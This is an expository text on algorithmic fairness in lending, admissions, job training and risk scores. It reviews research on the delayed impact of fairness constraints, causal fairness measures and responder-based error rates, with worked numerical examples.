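Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when such harm occurs. Their model covers one round of lending, in which repayment is the good outcome. A person with credit score x repays with probability ρ(x), which rises with the score. In the paper's simulation, repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score and default removes 150, so on average a loan changes the score by

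Δ(x) = 75·ρ(x) − 150·(1 − ρ(x)) = 225·ρ(x) − 150.

This is positive only if the probability of repayment is above two thirds. The model assumes that people whom the bank turns down keep their scores, so Δ(x) is the expected benefit of a loan, measured in points. The average change for a whole group is then

Δμ = Σ s(x)·d(x)·Δ(x),

where s(x) is the share of the group with score x and d(x) is the probability that the bank lends to them.

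The bank also has a break-even point. If a default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it profits only from people whose probability of repaying is above 80%. If a default costs ten times what it earns, the break-even point is about 91%. The paper assumes that the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's, because the bank loses the sum it lent in a default but earns only interest on a repaid loan. Under this assumption, a bank that maximises profit lends only to people whose scores will rise on average. It may turn down many others who would also have gained, but it cannot lower a group's average score.

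The outcome curve plots Δμ against the share of the group that gets a loan, with the bank lending to the highest scores first. The curve climbs as long as the next borrower's probability of repayment is above two thirds, and then it falls. At some lending rate it crosses zero and the group's average stays the same. Beyond that rate the average declines, which the paper calls active harm. Relative harm means that the group gains less than it would have gained from a bank that only maximised profit.

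An invented example shows how a fairness measure can move a group along this curve. In the disadvantaged group, 20 of every 100 people have a 90% probability of repaying a loan, 20 have a 70% probability and 60 have a 50% probability. A loan changes the average scores of these three subgroups by +52.5, +7.5 and −37.5 points, respectively. In the other group, 80 of every 100 people have a 90% probability of repaying and 20 have a 50% probability. A default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, so without a fairness constraint it lends only to people with a 90% probability, who make up 20% of the disadvantaged group and 80% of the other. The disadvantaged group's outcome curve is at +10.5 points when 20% get loans, peaks at +12.0 at 40%, and falls to zero at 72%.

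The bank must now satisfy a fairness measure, but it still wants to make as much profit as possible. It can lend more to the disadvantaged group, less to the other group, or both. Its choice depends on how large the groups are.

| Disadvantaged group's share of all applicants | Average change in its scores: no constraint | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | +10.5 | −3.0 | −4.8 |
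| 22% | +10.5 | −3.0 | +12.0 |
| 30% | +10.5 | +12.0 | +12.0 |

When the disadvantaged group is small, the bank lends to 80% of both groups under demographic parity. This is too many for the disadvantaged group, but the bank accepts the losses on that group's loans to keep its profitable loans to everyone else. When the disadvantaged group makes up 30% of applicants, these losses would be too large, so the bank lends to 40% of both groups. This is the best rate for the disadvantaged group, but half of the other group's borrowers lose their loans. Equal opportunity also changes from harmful to helpful as the disadvantaged group grows, but at a different group size.

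Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and that neither is always better. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group that the unconstrained bank accepts at a lower rate. Equal opportunity can reduce it when the disadvantaged group is so unequal internally that most of its good payers already have high scores and get loans. The group's true positive rate is then higher than the other group's, and the bank can equalize the rates by lending to fewer of its members.

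### The credit-score simulation

The paper applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. It estimated the probability of repayment at each score, separately for Black and white borrowers, from records of who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. The simulated population was 18% Black and 82% white.

For a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of the Black group, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as profit maximisation did. For a bank that loses ten times as much, none of the policies lowered the group's average. Such a bank turns down many people who would gain from a loan, so a constraint that makes it lend more can help them.

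The repayment rates come from data, but the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are assumptions, and the result depends on them. If a refusal lowered an applicant's score by 15 points, for example, a loan would be better than a refusal for anyone with a probability of repayment above 60%. The paper also shows that the fairness measures are less likely to do harm when a bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay and so lends to too few of them. The simulation is good evidence that demographic parity can harm the group it is meant to help under plausible conditions, but it does not show how often those conditions hold for real lenders.

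A bank that can predict these effects well enough to know whether a constraint helps could also target them directly. Liu, Dean and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average gain within a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes how to train a classifier under constraints of this kind.

### Repeated decisions

Banks and schools make such decisions year after year, and each round changes who applies in the next. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) summarises the research on this. A central finding is that a fairness constraint imposed in every round may not produce fairness over the whole period and may even harm the disadvantaged group. More hopefully, Somerstep and colleagues showed in 2024 that the effects of decisions can remove the conflict between common fairness measures that arises when base rates differ.

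An institution that achieves parity may not keep it. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two groups with equal advantages. In the long run they are equal on average, but chance alone repeatedly drives them apart before they come together again. If one group has even a very small advantage from its networks, the separation can become permanent. The paper concludes that reaching demographic parity is not enough, because gaps will always reappear. An institution would have to keep checking for gaps and correcting them. The model deliberately leaves out most of real life.

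The form of the constraint also matters. In the lending simulations of *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), one constraint penalised a wealth gap in either direction. In one setting it kept the gap in average wealth below 100 throughout, although the lead passed from one group to the other and back. Two other constraints did not counteract a new gap once the group that had been behind caught up. Whichever group was then ahead tended to extend its lead, and which group that was varied between runs. The first constraint's results also depended on how the lender learned its policy. With a different learning method, the lender lent too little to one group, which opened a gap of 745.

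A fairness requirement may also reduce an institution's utility less over many rounds of selection than in a single round. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) defines a policy as fair if it keeps the difference between the groups' average scores within a limit. The price of fairness is the utility that the institution loses by obeying this limit. In a single round, this loss can be arbitrarily large, even if the groups start out very similar. Over many rounds, simple policies that first invest in raising people's scores guarantee a small loss. These four papers rely on mathematical models and simulations, so they show which long-run effects are possible, but not which of them a particular bank or school would experience.

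### Policies that another policy beats on every goal

In the lending model, harm arises because the bank wants profit while borrowers want better credit scores. Other research argues that fairness constraints can also defeat the goals of the people who impose them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument about ordinary error rates. A decision-maker who wants the best overall result will select everyone above some threshold of risk or benefit. Even when that threshold is the same for all groups, their error rates usually differ because their scores are distributed differently. To equalize the rates, the decision-maker has to pass over some people above the threshold or select some below it.

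Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, extended the argument to causal measures, including counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness. They use the example of a college with a limited number of places. The good outcome is a degree, and Y(1) is whether an applicant would earn one if admitted. The college values an applicant with features x at

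u(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) + λ·m(x),

where m(x) is 1 for members of an under-represented group and 0 for everyone else. The weight λ is zero or positive and expresses how much an official cares about diversity relative to graduation. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if some other policy, with no more places, is better by the standards of every official, whatever their λ.

The theorem has three main premises. Officials agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all. They also agree on how to rank applicants within each group, so they disagree only about how much group membership matters. Finally, applicants' values vary continuously, which rules out large blocks of tied applicants. Under these premises, for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds or principal fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is a technical term,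 meaning roughly that the exceptions are coincidences that any small change in the population would remove. The theorem uses Y(1) as the label for counterfactual equalized odds, while Coston and colleagues used the baseline outcome Y(0), but the result also holds for their version and for ordinary equalized odds.

This invented example shows where the loss comes from, though it is not an instance of the theorem because some applicants are tied. A college has 55 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups.

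| | Majority, strong record | Majority, weak record | Minority, strong record | Minority, weak record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Chance of a degree if admitted | 80% | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Admitted under equalized odds | 30 | 0 | 17 | 8 |
| Admitted under an alternative | 29 | 0 | 20 | 6 |

Suppose the college admitted 30 majority applicants and all 20 strong minority applicants. It would then admit 40% of the applicants in each group who would earn a degree, but 15% of the majority applicants who would not earn one and only 7% of such minority applicants. To equalize these rates as well, it has to turn away three strong minority applicants and admit eight weak ones. It then has 40 expected graduates and 25 minority students, and no other policy that satisfies equalized odds produces more graduates from 55 places. The alternative policy is better on both counts,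 with 41 graduates and 26 minority students.

The general proof is similar. A policy that no other policy dominates must admit everyone above a cutoff in each group. If the college wants equal admission rates among future graduates, one group's cutoff determines the other's, and the number of places then leaves only one possible pair of cutoffs. That pair would also have to equalize admission rates among applicants who would not graduate, and there is no reason to expect that. Demographic parity and equal opportunity each impose only one such condition, so this proof does not rule them out.

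Nilforoshan and colleagues also simulated 100,000 college applicants, with fewer educational opportunities and lower average test scores in the target group. For every causal fairness measure they tested, another policy produced both more graduates and more diversity than the policy that satisfied the measure. The most extreme case was counterfactual fairness, which requires that an applicant would get the same decision if their race were different. To satisfy it, the college had to admit everyone with the same probability. If an applicant's race had been different, their test score could have taken almost any value, so their chance of admission must equal an average of the chances at all those scores. This also applies to whoever has the highest chance of admission, and an average can equal the highest value only if all the values are the same.

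The theorem's conclusion depends on which goals are counted. In the college example, the only goals are graduation and diversity, so treating equally able applicants equally has no value in itself. Someone who thinks a capable minority applicant is entitled to the same chance as a capable majority applicant might accept one fewer graduate in exchange, and the fair policy would then not be dominated. The second premise is also open to doubt, because officials may disagree about rankings within a group, for example if some give extra weight to applicants from poor families. The theorem also does not determine the size of the loss, which in the invented case is one graduate and one minority student out of 55 places.

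*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) returns to the same admissions example and proposes a different measure, based on the causal impact of decisions. A range of undominated policies satisfies it perfectly, so the conflict does not arise for every measure. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather have institutions state their goals, including diversity, and look for the policy that best meets those goals, though they admit that it is hard to estimate the effects and learn what people want. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues take a similar view in *Designing equitable algorithms*, arguing that popular constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can leave all groups worse off.

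### Fair risk scores and long-term unemployment in Switzerland

The college example uses invented applicants. In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) asked how fairness constraints would affect real jobseekers, using Swiss records of people who registered as unemployed in 2003. Of these, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, meaning they were out of work for 12 months without a break after a programme began. Zezulka and Genin examined whether this gender gap of 3.9 percentage points would shrink or grow if an employment service used risk scores to decide who gets a place on a programme first.

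A forecast of this kind combines past records with a description of the new policy:

P_new(Y = 1 | g) = Σ P_old(Y = 1 | g, x, t) · P_old(x | g) · P_new(t | g, x)

The sum runs over all features x and programmes t, and g is the person's gender. The first factor is how often people with features x and gender g became long-term unemployed after programme t. The second is how common such people are. The third, the only one that changes, is how often the new policy would send them to that programme. Besides the usual assumptions for estimating expected benefit, the formula requires that programmes work as well as before and that applicants are similar to those before.

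The simulation covered 32,148 jobseekers in the German-speaking cantons and had four steps.

1. Estimate each person's risk of long-term unemployment under six programmes and under no programme, with a doubly robust method. Vocational and computer courses lowered the average risk by about 11 points each, while job-search and employment programmes appeared to raise it slightly.
2. Train three models of the risk, one without a fairness constraint, one with demographic parity and one with equal opportunity. The unconstrained model identified more of the women who would become long-term unemployed than of the men, with a difference of 17 points.
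3. Put people in order of priority. One list, modelled on practice in Flanders, started with the highest risk. Another followed an Austrian proposal and started with people at medium risk.
4. Give each person in turn a programme that still had places, either the one with the best estimated effect for them or one at random.

The next table shows the results for the Flemish list when each person gets the best programme available.

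| Policy | Women long-term unemployed | Men long-term unemployed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual records | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Unconstrained scores, existing places | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Equal opportunity, existing places | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Unconstrained scores, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equal opportunity, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

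Both constraints produced a larger gender gap than the unconstrained scores, whichever list and assignment method the simulation used. The constraints make the distribution of women's scores closer to men's, which understates the women's risk. Women then move down the list, and men and women get roughly equal numbers of places on the effective courses. The unconstrained scores give more of these places to women because more women are at risk.

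Men do slightly better under equal opportunity than under the unconstrained scores, so the constraint transfers some of the benefit from women to men. Both groups do better under any of these policies than they did in the actual records. With the existing number of places, the constraint widens the original gap by only 0.2 points, and the study did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects. The difference is much clearer with five times as many places, but that case assumes courses work just as well when far more people take them, which is false if graduates take jobs from other jobseekers.

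The study also tested the claim that it is efficient to withhold help from people with the worst prospects. Overall long-term unemployment was the same under the Austrian list as under the Flemish one (38.6%), and the gender gap was slightly larger. Matching people to the programme with the best estimated effect lowered the overall rate by about 1.5 percentage points compared with random assignment. This gain may be somewhat overstated, because the simulation appears to use the same estimates to choose the matches and to evaluate them.

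### Inequality between people of different merit

The Swiss study treats the gender gap in unemployment as the problem to solve. Most fairness measures instead assess whether the institution treats people of equal merit equally. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) define merit as whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity, and distinguish it from the outcome that matters to the person, such as income. If an employer predicts productivity perfectly and hires everyone productive enough to be profitable, the usual measures will show no unfairness, even if one group is less productive only because it had worse schools.

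They illustrate the problem with an employer who receives a subsidy for hiring members of a disadvantaged group. Half of each group is productive. With the subsidy, the employer hires everyone in the disadvantaged group but only the productive half of the advantaged group. This violates predictive parity, because the average merit of those hired differs between the groups. If the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people, and predictive parity holds. Now suppose that a job is worth one unit of income and that members of the advantaged group already have one unit. With the subsidy, three quarters of the population have one unit and a quarter have two. Without it, a quarter have nothing, half have one unit and a quarter still have two. Abolishing the subsidy makes the employer fairer by this measure but leaves the unproductive members of the disadvantaged group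 with nothing.

Equal treatment of groups can also increase inequality within them. In another of the paper's examples, an employer meets a new predictive parity requirement by no longer hiring the less productive members of one group. The average merit of those hired is now the same in both groups, but some people have lost their jobs and nobody has gained one.

Kasy and Abebe then compared three versions of the COMPAS risk scores. The first lowers every Black defendant's score by one point and raises every white defendant's by one. The second uses the actual scores. The third simulates perfect prediction by giving the maximum score to everyone who reoffended within two years and the minimum to everyone else. They used a statistical model to estimate how many days each defendant would spend in jail under each version.

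| Version | Share of high-scoring defendants who reoffended (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Gap in days | Spread of jail time (interquartile range, in days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 12 | 24 |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 24 | 25 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 23 | 60 |

Predictive parity improves with each version. The racial gap in jail time roughly doubles from the first version to the second, then stays about the same. Perfect prediction mainly increases the differences between individual defendants. The estimates rely on unconfoundedness, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption here, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

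Not everyone will regard these differences as unjust. Many people think that someone who goes on to commit a crime has less of a claim to release than someone who doesn't, and a court also has to consider possible victims. The examples don't settle that moral question, but they show that anyone who uses a measure based on merit has already assumed an answer to it, because any inequality that follows from differences in merit counts as fair under such a measure, whatever caused those differences.

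Kasy and Abebe also ask who chooses an algorithm's goal, and they offer a way to infer from a policy whose interests it favours. If treating a person costs c and the expected benefit is τ(x), treatment is worthwhile only if the decision-maker gives that person's benefit a weight of at least c/τ(x). Suppose an employment office trains people whose chance of a job rises by 10 points and turns away others whose chance would rise by 30 points at the same cost. The office is then acting as if a job for someone in the first group were worth at least three times as much as a job for someone in the second. It may have a good reason, such as the first group's greater need, and others can use the calculation to ask for that reason.

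Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a vague connection to what happens to people, so one has to study the organisation and the politics around the algorithm. This seems too strong for cases like the Swiss one, where a statistical constraint had a predictable effect on women's employment. But predicting that effect required data on how well each programme worked and a description of how the employment service would use the scores, and the usual fairness measures include neither.

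## Accuracy and error rates redefined for treatments

An auditor who knows how well a treatment works for different people can keep the usual error rates but change what counts as a correct decision. A classifier is correct when its prediction matches the true label. A treatment policy might be correct when it gives a person the option with the better expected outcome, or when it treats the people whom the treatment would help and nobody else. Researchers have built fairness measures on both ideas, and these measures can give different results for the same policy.

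### The accuracy gap

Madras and colleagues used the better expected outcome. Let π*(x) be the action with the better expected outcome for people with features x. A policy's accuracy in group g is the share of the group's members for whom it picks that action:

Acc(g) = P(π(X) = π*(X) | group g)

The accuracy gap is the difference between the groups' accuracies. A policy that picks the better action for 90% of one group and 80% of the other has a gap of 10 percentage points. The idea comes from work on classifiers by Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag, in which an algorithm is unfair if it is much less accurate for one group than for another.

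Biased records are one reason a policy may be less accurate for one group. If officials gave the treatment more readily to white families, and these families also did better for other reasons, a model that predicts outcomes from the records alone may overestimate the treatment's benefit. Madras and colleagues built a neural network meant to avoid this mistake. They include race as a possible influence on both past treatment and outcome, and try to infer unrecorded influences from the recorded features.

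Testing such a model requires each person's outcome under both actions, which real records never contain. The researchers therefore took the features of real children from the Infant Health and Development Program, an American trial that provided intensive child care and home visits to premature babies with low birth weight. They then simulated the treatments and the outcomes, where higher outcomes are better. In the simulation, the mother's race, recorded as white or non-white, influenced who received the treatment. It also shifted the outcome by the same amount under either action, so it did not change how much a child with given features gained from treatment. Birth weight influenced treatment and outcome too, but the researchers hid it from the models. In harder versions of the test, they also removed one or both of the best remaining clues to birth weight, head size and the number of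 weeks premature.

The next table gives averages over 500 runs. Regret is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy the model recommends, so lower is better.

| Model | Regret: both clues kept | Regret: both removed | Accuracy gap: both clues kept | Accuracy gap: both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One predictive network | 0.37 | 0.81 | 4.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Four predictive networks, one for each combination of race and treatment | 0.31 | 0.59 | 3.4 points | 5.4 points |
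| Causal model with race as an ordinary feature | 0.21 | 0.59 | 3.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Causal model with race as an influence on treatment and outcome (two versions) | 0.19 | 0.55 | 3.0–3.1 points | 4.6–4.7 points |

The causal models clearly chose better treatments when both clues were available, with about half the regret of the single predictive network. The evidence on fairness is weaker because all the gaps were already small, and giving race its special role lowered the gap by half a point at most.

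A policy can get worse and still look fairer by the accuracy gap, as happened in the version with one clue removed. Regret rose for every model because the models had less information, but the accuracy gap fell for all but one. For the causal model with race as an ordinary feature, regret rose from 0.21 to 0.38 while the gap fell from 3.3 to 2.8 points.

Outside a simulation, the auditor must also estimate which action is better for each kind of person. If an institution uses the same model to choose treatments and to decide which choices were correct, the policy will be 100% accurate in every group by construction. A meaningful audit needs a separate estimate of expected benefit, preferably from a randomized trial.

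### Problems with counting correct actions

The best possible policy, π*, always has an accuracy gap of zero, since it matches itself for everyone. Kallus and Zhou contrast this with their own approach, which can find disparities even in an optimal policy. This matters because π* picks the action that is better on average for people with the same features, which may be the wrong action for many of them. Suppose that 50% of people with certain features succeed without a treatment and 70% succeed with it. Treating them all is the better action, so it counts as 100% accurate. But the treatment might harm as many as 30% of them, by a formula from Kallus's *What's the Harm?* (2022). A harmed person would succeed without the treatment and fail with it, and only 30% fail with it, so the harmed share can't be larger than that. If an office has detailed records on one group and sparse records on another,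 the best policy it can find would have an accuracy gap of zero, even though it may suit nearly everyone in the first group and make many hidden mistakes in the second.

The measure also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a policy makes ten mistakes per 100 people in each group. Each mistake lowers a person's chance of a job by 30 percentage points in Group A and by one percentage point in Group B. The gap in error rates is zero, although Group A loses an average of three jobs per 100 people and Group B loses 0.1.

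When a treatment benefits everyone and costs nothing, the better action is always to treat, so a policy's accuracy in a group is the share of the group that it treats. In the job-training example, if every kind of jobseeker gains at least a little on average, the policy's accuracy is 31% in Group A and 40% in Group B. The nine-point accuracy gap is the same as the violation of demographic parity, and again it does not reflect how much each kind of jobseeker stood to gain.

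An office with 71 places cannot send all 200 jobseekers on the course, so it might count treatment as the better action only when the expected benefit exceeds a threshold that reflects the cost of a place. This makes the measure more sensible, but the size of the gap between groups, and even which group does better, may then depend on the threshold.

### Error rates for people whom the treatment would help

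Kallus and Zhou start from the individual instead. In their version, a person's true label is whether they are a responder, meaning that they succeed only if treated. With 1 as the good outcome, such as a job, the two error rates become

TPR(g) = P(π(X) = 1 | Y(1) > Y(0), group g)

TNR(g) = P(π(X) = 0 | Y(1) ≤ Y(0), group g)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a group's responders whom the policy treats. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of the group's other members whom it leaves untreated. Unlike counterfactual equalized odds, this TPR separates responders from people who fail either way, so it would reveal the disparity under the policy described earlier, which got jobs for 20 people in Group A and nobody in Group B.

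The original policy in the job-training table has a true positive rate of 60% in both groups. Its true negative rate is 76% (61 of 80) in Group A and 73% (44 of 60) in Group B. The rates differ slightly because people who fail either way make up a larger share of non-responders in Group B than in Group A. The policy treats each response type at the same rate in both groups, so the difference does not come from unequal treatment of similar people.

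Kallus and Zhou think that for a beneficial programme, a gap in true positive rates is usually more serious than a gap in true negative rates, because people in one group who could gain from the programme miss out more often. A gap in true negative rates can still matter, because someone whom a course does not help to find a job within six months may still enjoy it, or find a job a year later. If one group's non-responders get more of the places, that group receives more of what Kallus and Zhou call the "benefit of the doubt", while responders who could have used those places go without.

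Liu and colleagues present the same true positive rate as a natural counterpart of the one for classifiers. Both rely on an assumption about who deserves the good decision: people with a good label in the classifier version, and people who would benefit in the responder version. The true negative rate is cruder because it groups people whom the treatment would harm with people whom it would not affect, so treating either counts as the same mistake.

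Equal true positive rates also do not mean equal gains, because people may value the same decision differently. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) makes this point about the ordinary version of the measure. A job found through a course may be worth more to someone with no savings than to someone whose partner has a good salary, but the measure counts each as one responder.

### Why data cannot settle these rates

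An auditor cannot calculate the responder rates from success rates alone, because success rates do not determine how many people a treatment helps and how many it harms. For example, if 50% of people succeed without the treatment and 70% succeed with it, the treatment could help 20% of people and harm none, or help 30% and harm 10%.

| | Helped | Harmed | Succeed either way | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
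| Nobody harmed | 20% | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Some harmed | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% |

In the first population, 50% succeed without the treatment and 20% + 50% = 70% succeed with it. In the second, 20% + 30% = 50% succeed without it and 40% + 30% = 70% succeed with it.

The office's records don't determine the true positive rate either. Suppose half of a group of jobseekers have a diploma, and the policy sends only those people on the course. Jobseekers with and without a diploma have the same success rates, 50% without the course and 70% with it. If the course helps 20% of each kind, half of the responders have a diploma, so the true positive rate is 50%. If it helps 40% of those with a diploma and 20% of the others, the rate is 40/60, or 67%. If those shares are reversed, the rate is 33%. The records would look the same in all three cases.

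Kallus and Zhou prove the general result with a similar construction. They add that the hidden shares can vary independently in each group, so the data do not determine the gap between groups either. Two groups with identical records could have equal true positive rates, or rates of 67% and 33%.

### A formula for treatments that harm nobody

The auditor can calculate the rates by assuming monotonicity, which here means that the treatment makes nobody's outcome worse. The derivation has three steps, all within a single group.

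1. By Bayes' rule, the share of responders whom the policy treats equals the share of responders among those it treats, times the share of the group it treats, divided by the share of responders in the whole group.
2. Under monotonicity, the share of responders among people with features x equals their expected benefit τ(x), since nobody is harmed and there is nothing to subtract.
3. The shares of responders in the first step are therefore averages of τ(X), which gives

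TPR(g) = E[τ(X) | π(X) = 1, g] · P(π(X) = 1 | g) / E[τ(X) | g]

The numerator of this fraction is the benefit the policy delivers to the group, and the denominator is the benefit the group would get if everyone in it were treated. So under monotonicity, the true positive rate is the share of a group's possible benefit that the policy achieves. The same reasoning gives the true negative rate, with 1 − τ(X) in place of τ(X) and untreated people in place of treated ones.

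For example, suppose a group has two cells of 100 people each, where a cell is a set of people with the same recorded features. The policy treats the first cell, where the expected benefit is 0.3, but not the second, where it is 0.1. The first cell has 30 responders and the second has 10, so the true positive rate is 30/40, or 75%. The first has 70 non-responders and the second has 90, so the true negative rate is 90/160, or 56%.

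### Ranges when the treatment may harm some people

Monotonicity is often only roughly true, so Kallus and Zhou also calculate how much the rates could change if the treatment harms a limited share of people. Among people with features x, the expected benefit τ(x) is the share helped minus the share harmed. If the share harmed is h(x), the share helped is therefore τ(x) + h(x), and the formula holds with τ(X) + h(X) in place of τ(X). The auditor doesn't know h, but can set an upper limit B on it and look for the values of h within that limit that make the true positive rate as high or as low as possible.

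The rate is highest if all the hidden harm is in the treated cell, because each person harmed there implies one more responder whom the policy treats. It is lowest if all the harm is in the untreated cell, where the additional responders go untreated. In the example with up to 10% harmed in each cell, the highest possible rate is (0.3 + 0.1)/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80% and the lowest is 0.3/(0.4 + 0.1) = 60%.

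The success rates limit how many people a treatment can harm, even if we don't choose a limit ourselves. Suppose that 40% of people in both cells find a job without the course, and that 70% of the treated cell and 50% of the untreated cell find a job with it. The course can then harm at most 30% of the treated cell and 40% of the untreated cell.

| Assumption about harm | True positive rate | True negative rate |
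|---|---|---|
| The course harms nobody | 75% | 56% |
| It harms up to 10% of each cell | 60% to 80% | 53% to 60% |
| No limit beyond what the success rates imply | 38% to 86% | 42% to 69% |

These ranges are as narrow as they can be without further assumptions. The gap between a first group and a second is at least the first group's lowest possible rate minus the second's highest, and at most the first's highest minus the second's lowest. If up to 10% of each cell is harmed, two groups that both looked like the example could differ by up to 20 points in either direction. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the evidence of a disparity is strong. Kallus and Zhou add that a responsible decision-maker should worry when the largest possible gap is big, even if the gap could also be zero.

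When a treatment has a small effect, even a little harm makes the ranges wide. If the expected benefits in the two cells were 0.03 and 0.01 instead of 0.3 and 0.1, harm to just 1% of people would mean the true positive rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Many social programmes have effects of about this size.

### Comparing rankings across groups

So far the policy has been a fixed rule. Agencies often rank people by a score instead, and each local office serves as many as it can. An auditor could compute each group's true positive rate at every possible cutoff, but comparing the resulting curves, one per group, can hide a disparity between the groups.

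Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a remedy for ordinary risk scores. Within a group, the AUC measures how often a score puts two members with different labels in the right order. The cross-group version, which they call xAUC, takes one person from each group:

xAUC(a, b) = P(score of a random person from group a with label 1 > score of a random person from group b with label 0)

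xAUC is the area under the matching curve, which plots one group's true positive rate against the other group's false positive rate as the cutoff varies.

Researchers compared rankings within and between racial groups, using COMPAS data from 6,167 defendants and a score they trained themselves. They labelled not reoffending, the good outcome, as 1. Within groups, the AUC was 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants, so the score looked slightly more accurate for Black defendants. But the score ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a Black defendant who did in 81% of pairs, and a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who did in only 60%. Calibration did not reveal this gap either, because the score was well calibrated for both groups.

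For treatments, the label is whether a person is a responder and the score is the expected benefit. Suppose an office estimates expected benefit exactly right and its course harms nobody. Half of its younger jobseekers have an expected benefit of 0.4 and half 0.2, while half of its older jobseekers have 0.3 and half 0.1. The ranking is about equally good within each age group, with AUCs of 0.62 for the younger group and 0.66 for the older one (counting ties as half). But a younger responder ranks above an older non-responder 85% of the time, while an older responder ranks above a younger non-responder only 43% of the time. If places run out partway down the list, older people who would have found work through the course will often lose their place to younger people who gain nothing from it.

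The office's estimates in this example are correct. The disparity arises because the course helps younger people more on average, so a large cross-group gap alone does not show that a score is faulty. Kallus and Zhou make a related argument about groups with different base rates. They say that anyone who considers a cross-group gap wrong must believe that a random innocent person from each group should face a similar risk of a bad ranking, whatever the group's rate of offending. They offer the measure as a diagnostic tool and doubt that adjusting scores to remove the gap is always appropriate.

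### An audit of job training in France

Kallus and Zhou applied the responder measures to a French experiment that randomly assigned jobseekers to a programme run by a public agency, a programme run by a private contractor, or neither. They compared the public programme with no programme among about 7,950 people, 3,385 of whom had been assigned to it. The public programme raised the share who found work by 2.3 percentage points.

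The audit examined a hypothetical policy of offering the programme to everyone whose expected benefit is above a threshold. The researchers estimated expected benefit on half of the data, calculated the error rates and their ranges on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The features they list include education, previous salary, work experience and number of children, but not age, gender or nationality. They compared groups by each of those three attributes at many thresholds.

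True positive rates differed little or not at all by gender or nationality. They differed by up to about 10 points by age, with responders over 26 less likely to get a place than younger ones. The cross-group rankings also favored younger people. A young non-responder was clearly more likely to rank above an older responder than an older non-responder was to rank above a young responder. True negative rates may also have differed by age, gender and nationality, and among non-responders, women were less likely to get a place than everyone else.

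Leaving age out of the features does not guarantee that a policy will serve age groups equally, because other features, such as years of experience, carry much of the same information. But the size of the age gap is uncertain. Responders were rare in this experiment, so the ranges for the true positive rates were wide. The analysis also ignored that some people did not take up the programme they were offered and that the chance of an offer varied by region.

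Later work on the same experiment also casts doubt on monotonicity. Kallus calculated the smallest share of people that each programme must have harmed, with a job within six months as the outcome. Overall averages cannot reveal any harm here, because the average effect is positive. Kallus instead uses people's features to identify those whom the programme seems to hold back, then estimates the average effect on them from the trial. If 10% of participants have an average effect of −5 points, for example, the programme must harm at least 0.5% of all participants. If the model identifies these people poorly, the minimum will be too low, not too high, so the conclusion is fairly safe. For the move from standard services to the public programme, the minimum was above zero, as was its confidence interval.

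So some people would have found work sooner without the public programme, perhaps because counselling took time they would otherwise have spent on applications. This means the simple formula for the true positive rate is not exactly right for this programme, and the ranges are a better guide. Because the average effect is only 2.3 points, even a little harm can change the estimated rates considerably. The audit gives good reason to investigate how such a policy would serve older jobseekers, but its 10-point figure is uncertain.

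### Whether a gap in error rates is unfair

Even if an auditor measured the true positive rates perfectly and found a gap, the policy might still have applied the same standard to everyone. Suppose a course harms nobody, and an office offers it to everyone whose expected benefit is above 0.3. Half of Group C has an expected benefit of 0.6 and half has 0.2, while everyone in Group D has an expected benefit of 0.4. The average is 0.4 in both groups.

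The office treats the upper half of Group C and all of Group D. It therefore treats 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the responders in Group C and 100% in Group D. No official favoured Group D, and anyone with the same expected benefit would have received the same decision in either group, as benefit fairness requires.

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the office's threshold, which separates people who just get a place from those who just miss one. Error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* therefore argues that error rates reveal more about how risk or benefit is distributed in each group than about the quality of the decisions.

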